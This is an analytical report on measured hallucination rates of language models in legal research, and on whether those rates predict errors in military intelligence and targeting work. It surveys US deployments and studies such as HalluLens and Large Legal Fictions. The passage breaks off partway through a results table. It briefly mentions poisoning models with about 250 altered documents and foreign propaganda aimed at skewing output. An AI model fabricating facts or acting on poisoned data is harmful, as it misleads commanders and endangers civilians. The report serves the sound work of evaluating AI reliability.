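# Hallucination rates of language models in law and medicine as a guide to military use

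## What a hallucination rate measures, and the military work it is applied to

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow the ones it already has. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. The models write fluently, but they sometimes hallucinate, which means they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers measured how often this happens in law and medicine, where models had invented court cases, journal articles and clinical details. Armed forces now use the same family of models to draft intelligence reports and to help choose targets. Few error rates for that work are public, and often nobody knows the correct answer well enough to score the model's. Whether the legal and medical rates can be used instead depends first on what they count.

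### Why fluent text can be false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, it predicts each next token in a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every token it could add, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the process. Later rounds of training, in which people rate the answers, make the output more useful, but the model still writes in the same way, with no step that compares the finished sentence with a record of facts.

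Usually the likely sentence is also true, because the training text repeats well-known facts many times. Errors are more likely with details that the text seldom contains. A legal citation has a fixed format (two names, a volume, a page), and a model trained on thousands of them can produce one in the same format for a case that no court ever decided. Many current products first fetch documents for the model to answer from, a step called retrieval. This gives the model better material to predict from, but it still writes the answer by the same process of prediction.

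Some theorists hold that engineering cannot eliminate hallucinations. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out a proof that for any computable model there is some computable "ground truth function", a rule fixing the one correct output for each input, on which the model errs infinitely often. The proof constructs this function specifically to differ from the model's output at one point after another. Cossio concludes that models should not make safety-critical decisions without outside checks or human control. That may well be right, but the theorem is weak support for it because it does not give an error rate. The theorem could hold for a model that is wrong on only one in a million of the questions people actually ask, so the rate in practice has to be measured.

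### What counts as an error

Suppose a staff officer gives a model an engineer's report on a bridge and asks for a memo. The report, dated April, gives a weight limit of 30 tonnes and notes a crack in the eastern pier. The model might cite a second inspection in June that never took place. This is fabrication, a hallucination that invents something. It might say that a convoy can cross at full speed and cite the April report, which contains nothing about speed. This is misgrounding, which means citing a real source that does not support the statement, even if the statement is true. The model might also make a plain error about the real bridge, such as giving the limit as 50 tonnes, or leave out the crack.

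The first three fit the definition of a hallucination. The omission does not, because every sentence left in the memo is true, but it could be the most dangerous of the four. Researchers define hallucination differently. Cossio counts the omission of crucial details from a supplied document as a hallucination when it makes the account of the source inaccurate. Two teams could therefore report different rates for the same memo without either making a mistake.

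Cossio also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. The distinction matters for military work because anyone with the engineer's report can find the 50-tonne error, but checking whether the report itself was right requires a visit to the bridge.

### Numerator, unit, questions and judge

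A hallucination rate is a fraction, so whoever measures it has to decide which errors to count and whether to divide by the number of answers, sentences, citations or whole documents. The choice of unit alone can change the rate greatly.

Suppose a model writes 20 memos of 50 sentences each, and a checker finds 10 false sentences spread over 8 of the memos. The rate per sentence is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The rate per memo, counting any memo with at least one false sentence, is 8 in 20, or 40%. Both figures correctly describe the same work. A vendor would presumably prefer the 1% figure, but the 40% figure is more useful to an officer who acts on a memo as a whole.

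Converting between a rate per sentence and a rate per document, in either direction, requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of being false, a memo of *n* sentences contains at least one false sentence with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 50 sentences this is 39.5%, very close to the example. For a brief of 20 sentences it is 18%, and for an assessment of 200 it is 87%. But errors often cluster, since one misread date can cause errors throughout a page. If all 10 false sentences in the example had been in one memo, the rate per sentence would still be 1%, but the rate per memo would drop to 5%. Researchers at Stanford who tested legal research tools used a third unit, counting hallucinations per answer.

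A hallucination rate depends as much on the questions as on the unit. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites results from HalluLens, a public test of hallucination, on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries. The models invented answers up to 94% of the time when asked about things that do not exist. The paper gives neither the models' names nor the date of the runs, so the results are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but they do illustrate how much a rate can vary with the question set. A test full of obscure or trick questions will produce a much higher rate than one that asks for summaries of short, clear documents.

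A hallucination rate also depends on who scores the answers, which may be an expert, a student with a checklist or another language model. Checking whether a court case exists is fairly mechanical, because the case is either in the law reports or it isn't. There is no such record for checking a sentence like "the unit is probably preparing to move", and two competent analysts may score it differently.

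A model can also decline to answer or state that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. Imagine two models that each face 100 questions:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, per question asked | Wrong, per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 48 | 12 | 12% | 20% |
| Model B | 0 | 82 | 18 | 18% | 18% |

Model A has a lower hallucination rate per question but a higher rate per answer, and it gives the user 34 fewer right answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero per question and be useless. When a question is about something that does not exist, however, the only right response is to abstain or point out the false premise. Any rate published without the number of abstentions is hard to use, especially in a headquarters, where an analyst under time pressure may rephrase a question until the model answers.

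### The military tasks

The simplest task is summarising and drafting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors advertise language models for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining a changing situation in prose. Officers claim large time savings. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, describes a tool that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, but he gives no figure for its errors. Summaries and drafts are the military work most like a lawyer's memo or a doctor's note, and a checker with the source documents could in principle score them the same way.

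Hallucinations are harder to count in fusion, where the model combines several sources, such as intercepted messages, satellite reports and public shipping records, into one account. The same MeriTalk article includes a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a vice president at the technology company Broadcom. A system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records names the units most likely to have readiness problems, an assessment that no single document contains. Lee was concerned about secrecy, but his example also shows the difficulty of counting hallucinations. Fused analysis is valuable because it includes statements that no single source supports, so a checker who marked every such statement as unsupported would reject good analysis along with bad. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, a chatbot combined sources in this way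 for the false report on a Chinese ship's cargo that CNN uncovered.

The last task is to propose, or nominate, people, vehicles or buildings for attack and to rank the proposals. US doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry summarise it, then requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves the strike. A model can fabricate a reason for a nomination, which is a hallucination in the ordinary sense. It can also rank targets wrongly even if every statement it makes about them is true, and a hallucination rate would not count that error.

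The military uses language models alongside image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label, such as "truck" or "launcher", usually with a score. A classifier can miss an object or mislabel one, but it cannot invent a document. The best-known accuracy figure for American targeting software is for this kind of object identification. Kane and Chaudhry report that, in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Maven system identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. That 60% is not comparable to a rate of invented court cases, because the task, the unit and the kind of failure all differ. A classifier's error can still make a language model's report false even if the model summarises its input faithfully, for example when the classifier labels a bus as a launcher and the label reaches the model as text.

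### What armed forces had deployed by late 2026

The United States has published the most about its plans. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and launched seven leading projects. One of them, Agent Network, covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, along with benchmarks for "model objectivity", but set no target for factual error.

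Another of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, is a portal that gives staff access to commercial models and is meant under the memo to reach all three million military and civilian personnel. It opened in December 2025 for unclassified work and had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the department added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). User counts don't show how much finished intelligence passes through a model, but some managers push staff hard to use AI. One official said that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

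At first, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was the only supplier for classified work. Military users reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for gathering and organising intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February. According to a BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, and the data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. How much of each target nomination came from a language model, and how much from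 classifiers or people, is not public.

Anthropic itself seems to have had no measured error rate for this use. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that one company official worried most that Anthropic had not validated the model as reliable for compiling targeting lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools.

By then Anthropic and the War Department had fallen out over the company's refusal to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 1 May the department widened the list of suppliers for its most highly classified networks, naming eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

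Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October the department stated that it had ceased all use of Anthropic's products. A federal appeals court had upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* identified no ruling by late that month. The conflicting dates make it hard to apply a measured hallucination rate, because a rate belongs to a particular model in a particular set-up, and an outsider cannot tell which model helped to write a given product that summer.

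It is also unclear whether the department is collecting its own rates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and the projects include systems that are not language models. But without monitoring, the department would have no count of errors in the field from which to calculate a rate.

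The public cases from other countries mostly involve software other than language models. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its face-recognition system, whose overall reliability Wood and colleagues describe as unclear. According to +972 Magazine, as cited by Kane and Chaudhry, Israel's Lavender system flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers estimated its error rate at 10%. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting. The 10% is the officers' estimate of the share of flagged people who were wrongly identified, not a hallucination rate.

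## Three views of what the civilian rates tell a military user

Armed forces publish few error rates, so people who argue about language models in war often borrow numbers from civilian tests. They disagree about how well those numbers predict military error rates. The civilian rate may be a minimum, since military facts are scarcer than court cases and harder to check. It may overstate the danger, since military systems often work from supplied documents and the people they assist make mistakes too. Or it may be of little use, because an error rate applies only to a particular system, task and group of users.

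### Civilian rates as a minimum

Heidy Khlaaf has argued hardest for this view. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, and came to AI from safety engineering, which aims to prevent fatal failures in systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) write that deep neural networks, the programs underlying language models, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". The call signs of a militia formed last month are not in the training text, whereas a published court decision appears there many times because later decisions and articles quote it.

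Khlaaf applied the argument to the war with Iran in a statement for *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East War* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026). She wrote that generative AI cannot handle novel situations in the fog of war, and that hallucinations are inherent in probabilistic models. She told Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) that she and others question whether such models can succeed in "any military settings at all". In an interview for PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she added that Russia and China have published propaganda meant to skew what models write. By her account, Anthropic has admitted that about 250 altered documents are enough to change a model's behaviour. Deliberate tampering with sources by foreign states is seldom a concern in legal research.

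Khlaaf does not say that a legal or medical rate is a minimum for military work, and *Mind the Gap* contains no hallucination rate. Her argument implies such a minimum only if models make more errors on less familiar material and military material is less familiar to them than law or medicine. Both conditions seem plausible. The sentence from *Mind the Gap* is too strong if taken literally, since a model can summarise a document written this morning, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that errors become more common as material gets less familiar.

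Further training on military data could make a model more familiar with the material, and Khlaaf and colleagues note that AI companies already do this with armed forces. They expect limited benefit, because even a model built exclusively for the military would keep the inaccuracies of the underlying networks. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether such a model would be wrong more or less often than a commercial model answering a lawyer.

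### The basis of the 50% figure

Khlaaf usually gives a number as well. In her statement of 5 March 2026, she said that generative AI systems fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", but named no study. On PBS two weeks later, she said that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30% in some situations, and then that "overall" the average for "these models" was as low as 50%. The Maven results are for identifying objects in images.

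The number has changed since. *Streamlining the kill chain* (Gupta, 2026) reports Khlaaf as saying that language models are often 50% accurate or worse, and that Israeli targeting systems such as Gospel and Lavender are as low as 25 to 30% accurate in some cases. The lower range is hard to reconcile with the 10% error rate that Israeli officers reportedly estimated for Lavender. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* in August, Khlaaf put the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of military AI at 30 to 60%. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told France 24 that AI models have "25 to 50% reliability", and the channel's summary gives no source for that figure either.

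So the 50% figure probably does not come from a test of language models. Its place in the PBS interview suggests that it is a rough average of image-recognition results, though Khlaaf has not said so. Neither such an average nor Maven's own score is a hallucination rate.

Khlaaf's comparison of 50% accuracy with flipping a coin is also misleading. A coin gives 50% only when there are two equally likely answers, and a program that picks the right label out of a hundred half the time does far better than chance. But beating chance does not make a target list acceptable if half the buildings on it are the wrong ones. Her argument about unfamiliar material is stronger without the number.

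### HalluLens in the Pentagon debate

Kane and Chaudhry use a figure with a clearer origin. They cite HalluLens, in which models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries, as evidence that reliability varies enormously by task and that Pentagon policy has not caught up. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the military rate starts at 27%, which they don't claim, so the design of the test matters.

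*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces three new tasks in which the model gets no documents. In the first, the model answers short questions about facts in Wikipedia, which most models have presumably seen in training. In the second, it writes long answers about the same material. In the third, it is asked about things the researchers made up, to test whether it declines to describe them. A program writes new questions for each run so that developers cannot train a model on the answers.

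The HalluLens rates may well be too high for an analyst who pastes a report into a chatbot and asks for a summary, because her task is quite different. In another respect they may be too low, because Bang and colleagues do not count every false answer as a hallucination. They compare an answer with what the model had access to, in its training data or its input. In their example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. Paris had hosted the Games by then, but the answer agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination on their definition. A pilot who relies on an equally outdated answer about an air-defence battery could be killed.

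The HalluLens questions about invented things, on which Kane and Chaudhry report failure rates of up to 94%, may be closer to intelligence work than they look. A lawyer usually asks about a law that she knows exists. An intelligence analyst may ask which missiles are stored at a site that holds none, and a model that accepts this false premise will name missiles that are not there. But the analyst would normally have some reporting on the site to give the model, while the HalluLens questions come with no source material. The 94% figure is therefore a good reason to test models on false premises in military material, but a poor estimate of how often they would fail there.

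### Civilian rates as an overstatement

Nobody seems to have published the opposite case in full. A vendor, a few officials and some scholars have argued parts of it, though the scholars mostly attach conditions.

The most specific claim is about supplied documents. In October 2024 the software company Primer, which sells to the US government, announced a "near-zero hallucination rate" for its platform. Its chief executive, Sean Moriarty, told Air Force Times that many AI platforms have a hallucination rate of 10% and that Primer had cut its own to 0.3%. The platform retrieves documents, writes a summary from them, then extracts the summary's claims and compares them with the source data. Primer says this last step catches over 99% of errors before they reach a user.

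This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the article gives no test set, unit or outside check. The risk of an error in a report depends heavily on the unit. If 0.3% of individual claims are false and errors are independent, a report containing 100 claims has a 26% chance of including at least one false claim. If 0.3% of whole reports contain an error, about one report in 330 is affected.

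The two published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If the checker corrects 99% of errors and leaves an error rate of 0.3%, the unchecked drafts must have had an error rate of about 30%, three times the rate Moriarty attributes to other platforms. Either Primer's underlying model made unusually many errors or the two figures count different things.

Comparing a summary with its sources is a sensible way to catch fabrication and misgrounding, but it cannot catch falsehoods in the sources themselves. Khlaaf and colleagues had made a related complaint about Primer, which advertised automatic targeting reports drawn from publicly available information. They describe such information as notorious for inaccuracy and misinformation. Moriarty himself conceded that human judgment can taint the data.

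Supplied documents do not always prevent fabrication either. According to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, when an analyst asked a chatbot to assess the Chinese cargo ship's manifest, it combined public data with secret signals intelligence and added nuclear weapons components that were not on board. One case cannot establish a rate, but a former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, results for commercial models are relevant to the military's tools as well.

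Another part of the case is that models have improved since researchers measured the early rates. Some military writers are cautiously confident about current systems. Perry, in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Air Force Fellows programme, assesses language models for decision support by character, competence and control, and titles his verdict "No Saints, but Some Serious Contenders". US Africa Command went further when it bought OpenAI's tools. According to Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces*, the command said they enhance "efficiency, accuracy, and scalability". She calls this alarming because, in her view, others have already shown that the tools consistently fabricate.

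### The hurried human

Probably the best argument for discounting the civilian rates is that human analysts make mistakes too. An analyst at the end of a night shift, with several hundred messages still to read, will misread some and miss others. If the model makes fewer mistakes than she does, using it reduces error, even if its hallucination rate looks very high on its own.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from a London defence think tank, notes that nobody could sort Israel's intelligence by hand and that armies adopt AI partly to avoid the errors of tired analysts. It argues that if more intelligence makes decisions more accurate, a system that sifts far more of it should reduce unintended casualties. This works only if the system seldom raises false alarms and does not miss relevant material. Based on the evidence from Gaza, the article concludes that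 Israel's use of AI had more to do with speed than accuracy.

American officials also talk mostly about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a clip on Democracy Now! that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. He gave no error rate. *Testing the Limits*, an article by Shoker and Dorsey on AI targeting and the laws of war, reports a Pentagon claim that new software for Maven and an AI assistant cut the time to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is different from being right.

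A human baseline would settle much of this. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Army's 2024 evaluations of object identification, in which Maven scored well below human analysts. Those evaluations used images and are now two years old, so they don't show how a current language model would compare with a tired analyst reading text.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that average human performance is the wrong standard for a system that can kill, because AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people. They would instead use thresholds of acceptable harm that a society sets in advance, following the example of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary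 life.

Critics of the human baseline are right that equal error rates can hide unequal risks. One model can repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, while tired analysts tend to make different mistakes. But a commander who switches the model off still needs someone to read the messages, so the human error rate matters for deciding whether to use the model, even if it can't determine how much error is acceptable.

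People on both sides agree more about low-stakes work. HCSS's *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, accepts that limits in correctness and reliability may matter little in some military applications, but urges care with weapons and with software that supports targeting. Khlaaf likewise told PBS that a mistake in an email is low risk. Errors may be just as frequent in such work, however, even if each one does less harm.

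### Tests in place

Shoker and Dorsey want testers to evaluate the model together with its data and interface, its operators, the command structure and the speed at which outputs turn into decisions. They argue that a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when thousands of outputs arrive and people have seconds to judge each one. AI companies mostly test models in controlled conditions, to compare them with competitors or to show what they can do. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support.

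Khlaaf gave PBS an example that supports them. She said the Air Force believed an image model it had for targeting was 90% accurate, but in practice the accuracy was 25%. If accuracy can fall that far below what the Air Force expected in its own use, a rate measured in legal research is unlikely to be the same in a military headquarters.

A model's hallucination rate can miss errors that come from the data it is given, as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, shows. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than to a discrete AI error. According to Business Today, an analyst had recorded years earlier in a digital tool that the former naval facility was now a school, but nobody had linked that tool to the main target database. A language model could have summarised the target database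 without hallucinating and still described the school as a military site.

Targeting software also works as a chain of steps. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a Substack essay by benvanroo, lists six steps in a simplified kill chain and reports that Maven could perform four of them as of 2024. If each of those four steps is right 90% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all four will be right only 66% of the time. A hallucination rate for the language model covers at most one step.

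Bang and colleagues, who built HalluLens, hold a similar view of benchmarks. They write that a good one should represent real uses, give stable results when repeated and stay out of the training data. They found that TruthfulQA, a well-known older test, fell short because its questions had entered the training data and some of its official answers were wrong. Questions about Wikipedia don't represent the work of a headquarters, so they are a weak guide to how a model would perform there. This is not a fault in HalluLens, which was designed to help developers improve their models.

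Instead of relying on borrowed figures, Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to compare models' target recognition with that of human analysts on classified operational data, run adversarial tests for hallucination on each new model version, and study how closely operators check outputs at the pace of real operations. Little of this exists. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for the department, but by August 2026 all three deadlines had passed and none had been established. Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's main operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. A former senior official told Defense One that AI companies cannot give units the support they need to understand when the tools work.

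Anyone who insists on testing systems where they will be used has to say what a commander should do until someone runs those tests. Vendors can also use this demand to dismiss any bad result by saying the test measured the wrong task. When the evaluation company Vals reported that leading models had misidentified civilians as military targets in simulations, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, that the test assessed image recognition and not competence in any real operation. The reply may be correct. But if tests run elsewhere never count and there are no tests in the place of use, nothing could show that a system is unsafe.

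Without military data, critics will keep using error rates from other fields, sometimes ones very unlike military work. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* notes that neither the Pentagon nor allied forces publish enough to assess their threat-prediction systems, and instead cites policing software, where fewer than 1% of predictions matched reported crimes. Legal research seems much more like intelligence reporting than crime prediction does. Some transfer (using a rate measured on one kind of work to predict error on another) is hard to avoid, so the useful question is which features of the work have to match.

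### Where the views part

What the civilian rates tell a military user depends largely on why models hallucinate. If the main cause is that some facts are rare in the training text, Khlaaf's argument is strong and military rates should be high. If models hallucinate mainly because they answer from memory, giving them documents should help about as much in a headquarters as in a law firm. Running the same questions with and without documents, on both common and obscure facts, would distinguish between these causes.

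People also disagree about whether the rate has fallen. Khlaaf says that hallucinations are inherent and that model providers expect them to persist. Both claims could be true of a model whose rate had dropped from 20% to 1%, and for many uses that drop would matter more than the remaining 1%.

Military tests would be better evidence than either argument. Testing a language model on real intelligence material, with a human baseline, would show whether the civilian rates were too high or too low for that task. Most of the percentages that people quote about targeting are results for image classifiers, which cannot show this.

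The two sides also disagree about whether people will catch the errors. Cooper relies on the human who makes the final decision. Khlaaf points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and told PBS that military operators typically have only a few seconds to decide whether to act on an output. Checking does sometimes work. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that a model translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military mistook a reference to a "payment" for a "payload" and so added people to a target list, but that the error was caught.

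The detection rate can matter more than the hallucination rate. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and checkers find 95% of its errors, 1% of its outputs reach a decision-maker with an undetected error. If a model is wrong only 2% of the time but its checkers have relaxed and find only a quarter of the errors, the figure is 1.5%.

All of these measurements need correct answers to score against, and in intelligence work the correct answer may never be known. Finding out what a ship is carrying may require boarding it, and most statements in an intelligence report never get that kind of check. Unless someone can estimate error without knowing the answers, even a test in the setting where the model is used will cover only the cases where the truth became known, and those may well be the easier ones.

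## Error rates measured in legal research and court filings

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* because he had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Chief Justice John Roberts raised the problem of hallucinations in his annual report on the federal courts that year. One brief can't show how often models invent law, but law is a convenient field for measuring the rate because each published decision has a known court, author, date and result. Researchers can check thousands of answers against these records.

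### Questions answered from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first systematic measurement of how often language models hallucinate about the law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin). In more than 800,000 queries, they asked four models 14 kinds of question about these cases. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They had no documents to consult and had to rely on their training.

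The easiest questions were whether a case existed, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones required a quotation, or the year a later court overruled the decision. The hardest included what the central holding was, meaning the rule of law that the decision establishes.

For nine of the 14 kinds of question, existing databases held the right answers, and the hallucination rate was the share of answers that differed from the record, with abstentions counted as non-hallucinations. For the other five kinds no such record existed, so Dahl and colleagues put each question to a model twice, on a setting that lets its answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong, because contradictory answers can't both be true.

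This second method is interesting for intelligence work because it finds errors without anyone needing to know the correct answer. But it gives only a minimum error rate, since it misses false answers that the model repeats consistently. When asked what happened to a case after the Supreme Court ruled, GPT-4 tended to answer that the litigation had ended. The Court often sends cases back for further proceedings, yet GPT-4 contradicted itself on only 8% of these questions.

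On the questions with recorded answers, the rate ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. (A later paper by several of the same researchers gives the upper figure as 82%.) These are averages over a set of questions that the researchers chose, and the rates for single questions differ enormously. GPT-4's results include the following:

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
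|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| What is its central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

For the first four questions, GPT-4 saw three worked examples before it answered. Dahl and colleagues found that examples made little difference overall, but quotations were an exception. GPT-4 gave a false quotation for 0.1% of appeals court cases without examples and for 64% with them. The low rate without examples is probably due to GPT-4 declining to quote, not to its knowing nearly every opinion by heart, and the examples probably prompted it to try. A reporting template with a box for a supporting quotation could have the same effect on a model used in a military headquarters.

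### Scarce facts

Dahl and colleagues provide the best evidence from law for Khlaaf's premise that models make more errors on less familiar material, but some of that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Across all the checkable questions, the models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on courts of appeals cases and worst on district court cases. This is partly because one question asked which court had decided a case and included the citation. The citation gave away the answer for Supreme Court cases, since only that court's decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*. The volumes for district courts cover 94 courts, so their citations didn't identify the court. GPT-4, however, made citation errors most often on Supreme Court cases, at least when it had seen examples. Its errors about central holdings were more common for the courts of appeals than for the Supreme Court, but the small difference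 between the courts of appeals and the district courts is within the sampling error for 100 cases.

Among the courts of appeals, the models tended to do better on the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits, which cover New York, Pennsylvania and California among other states, than on circuits in the middle of the country. This also fits the idea that fame helps. But they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

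Comparing cases within the Supreme Court shows the effect of a case's prominence more clearly, because the court and the questions stay the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by their position in the network of citations between decisions. Hallucinations became less common as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 the rate dropped sharply above roughly the 90th percentile. The models made the most errors on the oldest and newest decisions and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969. The newest decisions have had little time to attract citations and commentary, which may explain the errors on them.

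This is good evidence that scarcity in the training text raises the hallucination rate, although nobody counted how often each case appeared there, and famous cases may be easier in other ways. It is less useful for estimating a military rate. The models had trained on American case law, which probably included even obscure district court decisions but would not have included a classified report from last week. Extending the trend from rare facts to absent ones is a guess, and it applies only to a model working from memory.

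The models also named a few justices far too often when asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion. A similar mistake in an intelligence report would be to attribute a little-known militia's attack to the best-known militia in the area, and a reader might well find that plausible.

### False premises and false confidence

Dahl and colleagues also asked about things that had never happened. They named a real judge and a real case and asked about a dissent the judge had not written. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. It also gave an overruling year for 53% of the Supreme Court decisions that had never been overruled.

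Llama 2 accepted almost none of these premises, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it often replied that the case or the justice did not exist. In a separate test with worked examples, it denied the existence of every real case. GPT-3.5 had the opposite bias and almost always confirmed that a case was real, so its error rate was near zero on a test containing only real cases. A test that mixed real and invented cases would have revealed both biases.

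A high error rate would matter less if users could tell which answers to doubt. To test this, Dahl and colleagues drew ten further answers to each question, treated the share that agreed with the model's main answer as the model's confidence, and compared that confidence with accuracy. The average gap was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2, and the models were overconfident. With a gap of 0.19, answers that the model repeats 80% of the time might be right only 61% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong less often than the others, but its consistency was a worse guide to its accuracy than that of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. Getting the same answer to a repeated question should therefore not reassure an analyst much.

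### Tools that retrieve the law

By then, legal publishers were selling research products that used retrieval. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations in its Westlaw product "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Primer has since made a similar claim for its military platform, so outside tests of the legal products are relevant here.

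For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote 202 questions and preregistered them in March 2024, publicly filing the questions and their plan before the test so that they could not drop questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

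An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support a key statement. Refusals, and correct answers without citations, counted as incomplete. People with legal training scored every answer by hand. Another scorer marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85% of them. That is a respectable figure for such work, but the scorers had written rules and access to the law and still disagreed on roughly one answer in seven.

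The table below shows the results for the three retrieval tools. Its last column is calculated from the other figures and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
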